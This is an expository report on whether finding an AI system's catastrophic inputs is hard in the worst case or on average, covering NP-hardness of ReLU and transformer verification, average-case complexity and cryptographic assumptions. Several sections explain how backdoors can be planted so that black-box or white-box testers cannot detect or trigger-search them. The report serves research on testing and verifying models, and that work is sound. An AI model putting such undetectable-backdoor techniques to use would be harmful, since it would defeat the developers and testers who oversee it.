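# Is Finding an AI System's Catastrophic Inputs Hard in the Worst Case or on Average?

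## What does it mean for a catastrophic input to be hard to find?

A catastrophic input is an input on which an AI system does something that must never happen. A chatbot or an image classifier may behave well on almost everything its users give it and still have a few such inputs, because the possible inputs far outnumber those that anyone can test. Developers look for them by red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the system misbehave. The developer then trains the system to behave well on the inputs they find. If the search finds nothing, it is much less clear what the developer should conclude.

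Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, distinguishes between worst-case and average-case hardness. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some instances. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of the instances drawn from a stated distribution. Some problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, so a proof that an AI system exists whose catastrophic inputs no tester can find may have little bearing on the systems that companies build.

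### Models and detectors

The notation here comes from the Alignment Research Center's essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. $M$ is the AI system, and $M(x)$ is its output on the input $x$. The essay reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but, in this usage, not catastrophic. A catastrophe detector $C$ takes the system's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, so the catastrophic inputs are exactly those $x$ for which $C(M(x)) = 1$. If an output, such as the answer "yes", can't be judged without seeing the input, $C$ takes $x$ as well.

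The search is a well-posed computational problem only if $C$ is efficient. If the only way to judge an engineering plan were to build what it describes and wait ten years, catastrophic inputs could still exist, but a tester could find one without knowing it, and a search program would have no test for when to stop. If $C$ is a neural network, then $M$ followed by $C$ is a larger neural network with a single yes-or-no output, and the tester wants an input that makes the output yes. Real detectors miss some catastrophes and flag some harmless outputs, which limits any search that relies on them.

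### Five tasks

People who call catastrophic inputs "hard to find" may have any of five tasks in mind:

- Deciding: does $M$ have any catastrophic input at all?
- Finding: produce one.
- Recognising: given a particular $x$, perhaps one that a user has just typed, is it catastrophic?
- Estimating: if $x$ comes from a stated distribution $D$, what is the probability that $C(M(x)) = 1$? This is a tail probability, the probability of a very rare event.
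- Detecting tampering: did somebody alter this model, or did it come out of an honest training run?

Finding a catastrophic input also settles whether one exists. If $D$ gives every input some positive probability, then the exact tail probability is zero only when there are no catastrophic inputs, so computing it exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Estimating it roughly can be much easier. Recognising a catastrophic input takes the least compute in principle, since it needs one run of $M$ and one of $C$, but the Center's own scenario assumes that running $C$ on every output of a deployed system would take too much compute.

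### A secret value in a k-bit field

Suppose a model's input includes a $k$-bit field, such as an account number. The model behaves well unless the field holds one secret value $s$, in which case it does something catastrophic. If someone added this rule to the model, it is a backdoor, meaning a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs that meet a hidden condition. The value $s$ is the trigger that activates it.

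The first case is a tester with black-box access, who can only run the model on chosen inputs and see the outputs. Every wrong value of the field produces an ordinary output, so each failed try rules out only that value. With $k = 20$ there are 1,048,576 values. At a thousand tries a second, the tester can try them all in under 18 minutes, and on average finds $s$ about halfway through. With $k = 128$ there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ values, and even at a trillion tries a second, the tester would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all.

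The search is hopeless both because the space is so large and because a failed try doesn't reveal which bits are wrong. If the model's response time revealed how many leading bits of the field were correct, the tester could flip the first wrong bit after each try and would reach the 128-bit secret in at most 129 tries.

White-box access also gives the tester the model's full description, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine what a neural network does. If our model is a short program that compares the field with a stored constant, anyone who opens the file can read the constant, and a 128-bit secret takes no longer to read than a 20-bit one. In a trained network, whatever comparison it makes is spread across unlabelled numbers, and white-box access guarantees only that the information is somewhere in them.

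This report uses "black-box" and "white-box" as they are used in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a cryptography paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues that later sections draw on heavily. They use the words to describe the power of the person looking for a backdoor, and note that much of the earlier literature used them for the power of the attacker.

### Efficient algorithms and NP

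Complexity theorists usually count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. If an algorithm takes $n^3$ steps on an $n$-bit input, doubling $n$ multiplies the work by eight, whereas if it takes $2^n$ steps, adding just one bit doubles the work. Trying every value of a $k$-bit field takes exponential time in $k$, because there are $2^k$ values.

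The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives Sudoku as an example: solving the puzzle may take a long time, but checking a completed grid takes seconds. When $M$ and $C$ both run in polynomial time, the question "does $M$ have a catastrophic input of at most $n$ bits?" belongs to NP, because the catastrophic input itself serves as the proof. A tester who believes the answer is "no" generally has no comparable short proof.

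The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. It was still open at the end of November 2026. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his own confidence at 96%. If the answer were yes, a white-box tester could in principle decide in polynomial time whether a catastrophic input exists, and find one if it does. The tester would first use the decision procedure to check whether any catastrophic input begins with 0. If so, it would fix the first bit to 0; if not, and some catastrophic input exists, the first bit must be 1. Repeating this for each remaining bit would produce the whole input after about $n$ checks. The decision procedure has to work on every network, because fixing some of the bits turns the model into a different one. For narrower families of models, deciding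 can be trivial while finding is infeasible, as with the $k$-bit model discussed shortly.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether some setting of true/false variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause lists three conditions of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false", and is satisfied if at least one holds. The blog post *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* proves that looking for bad outputs is also NP-hard, even in very small networks.

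NP-hardness now suggests less about running time than it used to. Many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables $n$. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time. This changes little for a tester so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula of that size.

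The black-box count for the $k$-bit model follows from counting alone, so it does not depend on any of this and would hold even if P equaled NP. Hardness depends on unproved assumptions only when the tester can read the model.

### Hard on average over what?

In the technical sense, hardness is a property of a family of problems, not of a single instance. For any one model that has a catastrophic input, a very fast program exists that prints that input, which is already written into its code, though nobody may know which program that is. The statement "this model's catastrophic input is hard to find" therefore has no exact meaning until someone specifies the family of models the model belongs to. Worst-case hardness then means that every efficient method fails on at least one model in the family.

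Average-case hardness requires a distribution as well as a family of instances. Leonid Levin began the theory of average-case complexity in 1986. As *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) recounts, he observed that many NP-hard problems might be easy for most inputs, or for most of those that matter in practice, and proposed measuring difficulty relative to a distribution. The theory therefore studies "distributional problems", each of which pairs a problem with a distribution over its instances. The choice of distribution can determine whether a problem is hard on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *Average-Case Complexity*, even discuss a distribution for which worst-case and average-case hardness are equivalent.

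"Hard on average" can refer to two different averages. In complexity theory, the "input" is the instance of the problem. When the problem is to search a network for catastrophic inputs, the instance is the network, so the average is over networks. In ordinary talk about AI testing, "on average" more often means over the inputs that users send.

Averaging over networks means asking how well a method does on a model drawn at random from some population. In the $k$-bit example, if $s$ is equally likely to be any 128-bit value, every black-box method does badly on nearly every model. If whoever wrote the rule instead chose $s$ from a thousand famous dates, a tester who guesses this needs at most a thousand tries, even though the field is still 128 bits long and the worst case is just as bad. For real systems, the relevant population is the models that training produces, and nobody can write down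 that distribution.

Averaging over inputs means holding the model fixed and drawing $x$ at random. If the field is uniformly random, the tail probability is $2^{-k}$, about one in a million for $k = 20$ and about $3 \times 10^{-39}$ for $k = 128$. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team the same way, since it generates inputs and so defines its own distribution, with some probability of success even when no attempt has succeeded yet. The distribution in deployment may be quite different. If the field holds today's date and $s$ is next New Year's Day, a test on past dates will find a catastrophe rate of zero, but every user that day will trigger the catastrophic behavior.

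We can also average over both. If the tester fixes any list of $q$ different field values in advance and $s$ is uniformly random, the list contains $s$ with probability $q/2^k$. A million tests find the secret with probability about 95% when $k = 20$, but only about $3 \times 10^{-33}$ when $k = 128$. In the second case, a clean result gives the tester almost no new information.

The average over networks also explains how estimating the probability of a catastrophic input can be easier than deciding whether one exists. The Center imagines a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input, read as a setting of true and false, satisfies a particular 3-SAT formula. One of its examples has three clauses over five variables, and 20 of the 32 possible settings satisfy it, a probability of 0.625. A clause on three different variables fails for one setting in eight, so treating the clauses as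 independent gives an estimate of $(7/8)^3$, or about 0.67, without trying any setting. For a large formula with $m$ clauses, the same method gives $(7/8)^m$, which is exactly the expected value of the probability if the formula was drawn at random. Yet deciding whether a given random formula has any satisfying setting can be infeasible. The estimate is correct on average over random formulas but may be wrong about a particular formula, whose true probability could be zero. It would be badly wrong if training had selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it.

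### One-way functions and indistinguishable models

The reader of the code found $s$ at once because the program stored it openly. Cryptography can prevent this with a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. If we pick $s$ at random and publish $f(s)$, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding $s$ or any other input with the same output. A chance is negligible if, for every polynomial $p$, it stays below $1/p(n)$ once the length $n$ of $s$ is large enough.

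One-wayness is an average-case property, and its definition specifies the input distribution. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse, so a result that relies on one-way functions assumes more than P ≠ NP. Candidate one-way functions can also fail. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed, in December 2026, a new and valid discovery that threatens encryption algorithms now in use, without naming the algorithms. Breaking one algorithm would undo any backdoor or guarantee built on it, but would not show that one-way functions do not exist.

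We can now rewrite the $k$-bit model so that its code contains $y = f(s)$ instead of $s$, and so that it misbehaves when $f$ applied to the field equals $y$. For simplicity, we take $f$ to be a permutation of the $k$-bit values, so exactly one field value triggers the catastrophe. Someone reading the code can see this but still cannot work out which value it is. With $k = 128$ and a uniformly random field, the five tasks differ in difficulty as follows.

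| Task | Black-box access | White-box, $s$ stored openly | White-box, only $f(s)$ stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | infeasible | immediate | immediate |
| Finding | infeasible | immediate | infeasible |
| Recognising | one run | one run | one run |
| Estimating | cannot tell $2^{-128}$ from zero | exactly $2^{-128}$ | exactly $2^{-128}$ |
| Detecting tampering | infeasible | immediate | immediate |

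Goldwasser and colleagues build a backdoor of the right-hand kind into an arbitrary classifier, using digital signatures.

Tampering can be harder to detect than it is in this table, and describing those cases requires the idea of computational indistinguishability. Suppose honest training produces models from one distribution and a saboteur produces models from another. The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell their samples apart much better than by guessing. Formally, for every polynomial-time test $A$ that outputs 0 or 1, the probability that $A$ outputs 1 differs by only a negligible amount between honest and sabotaged models.

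The difficulty depends on the tester's access to the model. A black-box tester who makes $q$ queries to the $k$-bit model gains an advantage of at most about $q/2^k$ over guessing, which is negligible for any number of queries polynomial in $k$. Black-box testing therefore can't feasibly distinguish the sabotaged model from its clean twin, but a quick look at the code is enough to tell them apart.

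Even a perfect test for tampering would not show whether a model has catastrophic inputs. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* observes that the test does not account for whether the model already had backdoors. Training can leave catastrophic inputs in a model even when nobody plants them, and that model would pass the test.

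## Does worst-case hardness make the search hard on average?

It is NP-hard to decide whether a neural network has a catastrophic input, or to find one, even with white-box access to the network. For each 3-SAT formula, the proof constructs a network that can produce a catastrophic output only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. Companies don't build networks this way, so the proof doesn't establish how hard these tasks are on average across trained networks.

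### From a 3-SAT formula to a network

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a simple artificial neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. We write this last step as $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the sum. A network with one hidden layer feeds its input to a row of these neurons and outputs a weighted sum of their values. We count the network's output as catastrophic when it reaches a threshold, so the catastrophe detector only has to compare two numbers.

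The variables of a formula are true or false, but the inputs of a network can be any real numbers, so the construction has to make in-between values useless. For each variable, four neurons compute a reward:

$$r(x) = \sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) - 2\sigma(x-1) - 2\sigma(-x-1)$$

The reward rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = \pm 1$ and falls beyond those points. $+1$ stands for true and $-1$ for false. For each clause, one neuron subtracts a penalty. For the clause "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is true or $x_3$ is false", the penalty is $\sigma(-x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. If all three conditions fail, the three variable terms add up to 3 and the penalty is 1. If at least one condition holds, they add up to at most 1 and the penalty is 0.

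The gadget and the example below come from *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, a personal web page with no standing of its own, but a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. The formula has four variables and four clauses, all of which must hold:

| Clause | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is true or $x_3$ is false | $\sigma(-x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ |
| $x_1$ is false or $x_3$ is true or $x_4$ is true | $\sigma(x_1 - x_3 - x_4 - 2)$ |
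| $x_2$ is true or $x_3$ is false or $x_4$ is false | $\sigma(-x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 2)$ |
| $x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false or $x_4$ is true | $\sigma(-x_1 + x_2 - x_4 - 2)$ |

The corresponding network has 20 neurons, and its output is the sum of the four rewards minus the sum of the four penalties.

The threshold is 4. Here are four inputs:

| Input $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ | Total reward | Total penalty | Output |
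|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| $(-1, 0, 1, 1)$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $(0, 0, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting every variable to true satisfies the formula, and the output reaches the threshold. The assignment in the second row makes two clauses false. Changing $x_2$ to 0, which is neither true nor false, removes both penalties but also removes the reward for $x_2$, so the output stays below the threshold. Nine of the 16 assignments satisfy this formula, and the network has exactly nine catastrophic inputs.

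For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the network has $4n + m$ neurons and the threshold is $n$. The output never exceeds $n$, and equals $n$ only if every input is $+1$ or $-1$ and every clause holds. A catastrophic input is therefore a satisfying assignment, and an efficient method for deciding whether such networks have a catastrophic input would decide 3-SAT efficiently.

The argument still holds with rounding errors. Suppose no assignment satisfies the formula, and each clause uses three different variables. For any real input, let $d_i$ be the distance between $|x_i|$ and 1, which is the reward lost on variable $i$. If we read the signs of the inputs as an assignment, at least one clause is false, and its penalty is at least 1 minus the sum of the $d_i$ of its three variables. The lost reward and the penalty total at least 1, so the output is at most $n - 1$. A threshold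 of $n - \tfrac{1}{2}$ would therefore separate satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas just as well.

### Published classifications

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a program that verifies ReLU networks and tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They also argued that the verification problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) agreed with the claim but found flaws in the proof. One gadget in the proof was supposed to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also accepted everything in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one whose output is zero only at exactly 0 and 1.

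The other half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues had the tester guess an input and check it, but didn't show that a suitable input can be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead had the tester guess whether each neuron is on or off. Once these states are fixed, the network is linear, and a standard method, linear programming, finds a suitable input of manageable length if one exists. So the problem is easy for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, however many inputs they have. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For deeper networks, it is NP-hard even when the weights take only three values: one negative, one positive and zero.

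Language models are transformers, a more complicated kind of network. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the problem of deciding whether some input makes a given transformer encoder produce a chosen answer. For the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every encoder. With fixed-width arithmetic, as on real hardware, it is decidable, but some versions are hard for NEXPTIME, a class that contains all of NP and some provably harder problems. These results depend on allowing very long inputs. If inputs have at most $n$ bits and the model runs in polynomial time, the problem is still in NP.

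Looking for a trigger can be harder than looking for a single bad input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies triggers that consist of a patch written over a fixed part of the input, such as a few pixels of an image, which forces the same answer whatever the rest of the input holds. Deciding whether such a patch exists is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, because the patch must work for every possible rest of the input. Even a tester with a perfect solver for NP problems could not in general settle the question with a polynomial number of calls, unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists don't expect. The paper's other security questions range from ones no harder than ordinary verification, such as whether a risk score ever falls when a risk factor rises, to ones that are probably much harder, such as whether small errors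 in the stored weights could make the network unsafe.

Wurm's proof requires the patch to use values from a finite list. If the patch can use any real number, a value halfway between true and false makes a variable and its negation both count as false. In our example, using the halfway value lost more than it gained, but in Wurm's networks it can make a clean model look backdoored. Wurm suggests this is one reason programs that reconstruct triggers by continuous optimisation often return "triggers" that nobody planted.

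### Random noise on the weights

The hard networks in these proofs have very particular weights, so a little noise might make them easy. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on some contrived instances but is fast after slight random changes to their numbers. Smoothed analysis studies this mixture of worst and average case, in which an adversary picks the instance and then random noise is added to it.

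Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that exact verification of ReLU networks remains hard when random noise is added to their parameters. The proof starts from Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Soltanalian turns a formula with $m$ clauses into a network with about $4m$ ReLUs whose largest possible output is $(m - u)/3$, where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. With the threshold set halfway between the two cases, the network's maximum is at least $m/60$ from the threshold in either case.

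The total noise across all the weights also grows in proportion to $m$. If the weights lie between $-1$ and 1 and the noise on each has standard deviation $2^{-11}$, the total stays below $m/60$ except with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$. The noisy network therefore almost always has the same answer as the original. A verifier that is always correct, and fast on average over the noise, would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which few theorists think exists.

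The margin in this proof has to grow with the network. Soltanalian tested networks built from up to 128 blocks. The noise that the proof could tolerate stayed near 0.0011 at all sizes when every block had a defect, but fell from 0.0012 for one block to 0.0000085 for 128 when only one block did. A large model with one isolated catastrophic input is more like the single-defect network, so this argument doesn't establish that finding the input would stay hard after noise is added. The proof also lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem doesn't imply that typical trained networks are hard.

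### Levin's distributional problems

To talk about typical networks, we need to pair the problem with a distribution, as Levin did. The problem is whether a network has a catastrophic input, and the distribution is over the networks that some training process produces.

Defining "efficient on average" takes some care, as *Average-Case Complexity* explains, because a change of machine can turn a polynomial average running time into an exponential one. Suppose an algorithm takes $n^2$ steps on every $n$-bit instance except one, which takes $2^n$. If all instances are equally likely, the average is about $n^2 + 1$ steps. On a machine that squares the number of steps for each instance, the one bad instance takes $4^n$ steps and the average exceeds $2^n$, even though every other instance still takes only $n^4$. Levin's definition instead requires that long runs be rare. An algorithm is polynomial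 on average if, for some constant $c > 0$, the probability that it takes more than $T$ steps is at most a polynomial in $n$ divided by $T^c$.

Reductions between distributional problems must also account for how likely each instance is. An ordinary reduction may turn typical instances of one problem into very rare instances of another, and then an algorithm that works on typical instances of the second problem wouldn't help with the first. Levin requires that a reduction produce each instance at most polynomially more often than the target distribution does. The 3-SAT construction doesn't meet this requirement for any realistic training process, because such a process has almost no chance of producing a network with exactly the weights the construction specifies.

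Levin found a problem that is complete in this theory. The problem, called bounded halting, is to decide whether a given program that can make guesses can accept a given input within a given number of steps. If bounded halting is easy on average for uniformly random instances, then every NP problem is easy on average under a wide range of distributions. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin extended that range to every distribution that an efficient program can sample from. Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed that it would then also be easy to find solutions, not just to decide whether they exist.

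Training is an efficient program that turns random numbers into weights, so the theory covers the networks it produces. If bounded halting were easy on average, some efficient algorithm would find a catastrophic input whenever one exists, except after a small fraction of training runs. The size of that fraction matters. If one run in a million produces a model with a catastrophic input, an algorithm that fails on one run in a thousand could miss every such model.

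If bounded halting is hard on average, then some samplable distribution of NP problems is hard, but training might not produce that distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe applying the theory to natural problems and distributions as an outstanding open question.

### Five possible worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo described five worlds that were consistent with what theorists had proved.

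| World | What holds there |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close enough in practice |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but every NP problem is easy on average under every samplable distribution |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists |

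Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over an open line. Everyone who relies on it is betting on Cryptomania.

A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. In Heuristica, the NP-hardness proof for networks still holds, but a tester could find the catastrophic inputs in almost every network that any feasible process produces. Hard networks would exist, though nobody would come across one without extraordinarily bad luck or an infeasible amount of computation.

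The obvious way to rule out Heuristica assuming only P ≠ NP is a reduction that solves 3-SAT on every formula by calling an algorithm that works only on typical instances of some other NP problem. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed that a restricted kind of reduction almost certainly can't do this, and Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to all non-adaptive reductions, which fix all their questions to the algorithm before seeing any answers. Such a reduction would give short proofs that a formula has no satisfying assignment. A prover would answer the questions and back every "yes" with a solution. A verifier who knew roughly what share of typical questions have the answer "yes" would notice if the prover said "no" too often. Few theorists believe that every unsatisfiable formula has such a short proof, and if every one did, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

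This barrier applies to a method of proof and is not evidence that the search is easy on average. A reduction could still choose later questions based on earlier answers, or it could examine the code of the average-case algorithm instead of only calling it. Bogdanov and Trevisan report that Dan Gutfreund and Amnon Ta-Shma have made some progress on the second approach. They also report that Adi Akavia and colleagues found a similar barrier to deriving one-way functions from NP-hardness.

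### Lattices and random formulas

Lattice problems do have a reduction from the worst case to the average case. A lattice is a regular grid of points in $n$-dimensional space, made up of all whole-number combinations of $n$ given vectors. Finding a lattice's shortest nonzero vector seems to be very hard when $n$ is large. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that anyone who could find short vectors in random lattices of a certain kind could also find approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. In 2005 Oded Regev used a quantum reduction to prove a similar theorem for learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret vector from many random linear equations modulo some number $q$, each with a small random error.

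These theorems don't get around the barrier, because they start from approximation problems that probably aren't NP-hard. Ajtai's and Regev's reductions allow the approximate answer to be off by a factor that grows with $n$, and with a factor that large, both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. A random lattice problem is as hard as the worst case of a problem that theorists believe is hard, but they haven't shown that its hardness follows from P ≠ NP.

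The value of such a theorem depends on the problem it starts from. *Beyond LWE* (2026) discusses a reduction for learning parity with noise, which is similar to learning with errors but works with single bits, some of which are flipped. The reduction covers only noise levels so high that each bit is nearly random, not the levels that public-key encryption uses. An algorithm also already solves its worst-case problem in only slightly more than polynomial time. The hardness proof for ring-LWE, a faster variant of learning with errors with extra algebraic structure, assumes that problems on "ideal lattices" are hard in the worst case. Daniel J. Bernstein argued on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that attacks on some of these lattices have left no expert willing to rely on them.

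Random 3-SAT has no comparable worst-case guarantee. If the number of clauses is well below about 4.27 times the number of variables, almost every random formula has a satisfying assignment, and fast programs usually find one. Well above that ratio, guessing that a formula has no satisfying assignment is nearly always correct, but proving it for a particular formula seems to be hard unless the formula has far more clauses, roughly $n^{1.5}$ for $n$ variables. The construction above turns a formula in this hard range into a network that almost certainly has no catastrophic input, though no known efficient method can certify this. Average-case theory distinguishes algorithms that are usually right from errorless ones, which may fail to answer but never answer wrongly. A regulator who wants a guarantee for one particular model needs an errorless algorithm.

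A saboteur would choose a secret solution first and then write a formula that it satisfies. The obvious way to do this is to generate random clauses and keep only those the solution satisfies, but this is insecure. Each clause has three conditions, so there are eight possible true/false patterns, and this method removes the one in which all three are false. Across the remaining seven, each condition is true four times and false three times. If a variable appears in many clauses, a tester can therefore infer its secret value by counting whether it appears more often with or without "not".

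The saboteur can hide the imbalance by using only clauses in which exactly one or exactly three conditions are true, so that each condition is true half the time. But each clause then fixes whether the number of true variables among its three is odd or even. This is a linear equation, and the tester can solve the system with school algebra. If the saboteur makes a random share of the equations wrong, that method fails, and the tester faces a form of learning parity with noise. Choosing random instances of an NP-hard problem is therefore not enough to keep a planted solution hidden.

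### The assumptions behind hidden backdoors

Researchers who construct hidden backdoors start from problems they assume are hard on average. The table lists the main assumptions in their usual form.

| Assumption | What the attacker of the assumption receives | What no efficient algorithm can do |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions | $f(s)$ for a random $s$ | Find any input with that output |
| Learning with errors | Random linear equations with small errors | Recover the secret, or tell the equations from random numbers |
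| Planted clique | A random graph, possibly with extra edges that join every pair within a hidden group of vertices | Tell whether the group is there |
| Sparse PCA | Random data points, possibly more spread out along a direction that involves few coordinates | Tell whether the direction is there |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | A scrambled version of one of two equally long programs that compute the same function | Tell which program it was |

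Researchers refuted several famous hardness hypotheses in the autumn of 2026. Two of them concern problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the distance between every two points in a network of $n$ points. The textbook methods take about $n^2$ steps for 3SUM and $n^3$ for APSP, and theorists had assumed that these exponents could not be lowered. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, gave a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extended the refutation to sums of any fixed odd number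 of terms.

None of the assumptions in the table depends on these hypotheses. Cryptographers need problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, so it makes no difference to them whether a problem takes $n^2$ steps or $n^{1.9992}$. Another hypothesis that Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted has "clique" in its name but is unrelated to planted clique. It concerns the exact exponent for finding a small group of vertices whose connections have weights that add up to zero.

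The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closer, because an algorithm for 3-SAT can attack any one-way function. The attacker writes "this input produces that output" as a formula with roughly one variable for each step of computing $f$, and solves it. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm, as given in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial times

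$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

For large $n$, this exponent is still much larger than $n^{0.99}$. The standard definition of a one-way function rules out only polynomial-time attacks, and the stronger assumption of subexponential security rules out attacks that take time $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ for some small $\varepsilon$. The new algorithm is consistent with both, but it refutes any claim that inverting a function takes time $2^{cn}$ when computing the function takes only about $n$ steps. Simpler proofs have followed, including one that Cook reported in late November in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

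The new algorithm is also of little use for searching a trained model. The formula for "this network produces a catastrophic output" needs about one variable per computing step, and a large model performs far more steps than it has input bits, so trying every input would be faster.

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes from these refutations that lower bounds resting on no hypothesis have become more important. Nobody has one that is anywhere near strong enough, either for inverting functions or for searching networks with white-box access.

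Attacks have also weakened individual candidates for one-way functions and related tools. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a better attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher and an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Neither attack affected a system in use. Cryptographers have many other candidates, and Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is.

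In August, Simon (2026) announced a quantum algorithm that would also solve learning with errors in polynomial time, in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. Another preprint soon claimed to prove that the algorithm could not work, and Simon added a note that the objection was being evaluated. *Beyond LWE*, written in October, treats a break of this kind as counterfactual.

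In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on module lattices, which have extra structure that makes encryption faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers who saw the results in advance, gives the running time as $n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\log n}$, where $n$ is the size of each structured block and $k$, the rank, is the number of blocks. For fixed $k$, this is quasi-polynomial, or only slightly slower than polynomial. The attack works on some versions of ring-LWE and module-LWE. Anthropic found no better attack by conventional computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Plain learning with errors uses unstructured lattices, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind them. Goldwasser and colleagues' lattice-based backdoor also relies on unstructured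 lattices, so the attack doesn't apply to it.

Even the structured systems in use are impractical to break for now. The American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n$ at 256 and gain security by raising $k$. CIRG estimated that breaking their smallest versions this way would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations that use the standards to do nothing for the moment. Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's (2026) *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thought the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on rank. CIRG also mentions a separate attack on structured lattices, which uses the 3-SAT algorithm on conventional computers and takes slightly less than exponential time.

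Planted clique and sparse PCA are weaker foundations than the assumptions cryptographers usually prefer. In a random graph on $n$ vertices, where each pair is joined with probability one half, the largest fully connected group has about $2\log_2 n$ members. Efficient algorithms can find a planted group of at least about $\sqrt{n}$ members, so the assumption covers only groups well below that size. Trying all sets of about $2\log_2 n$ vertices takes only quasi-polynomial time, so planted clique can't be exponentially hard. Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed in 2013 that some cases of sparse PCA are hard if planted clique is. The 3SUM, 3-SAT and lattice algorithms of 2026 do not give a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem.

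In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published the first construction of indistinguishability obfuscation from widely accepted assumptions. It relies on the subexponential security of several problems, including a version of learning parity with noise. Another concerns elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could solve it.

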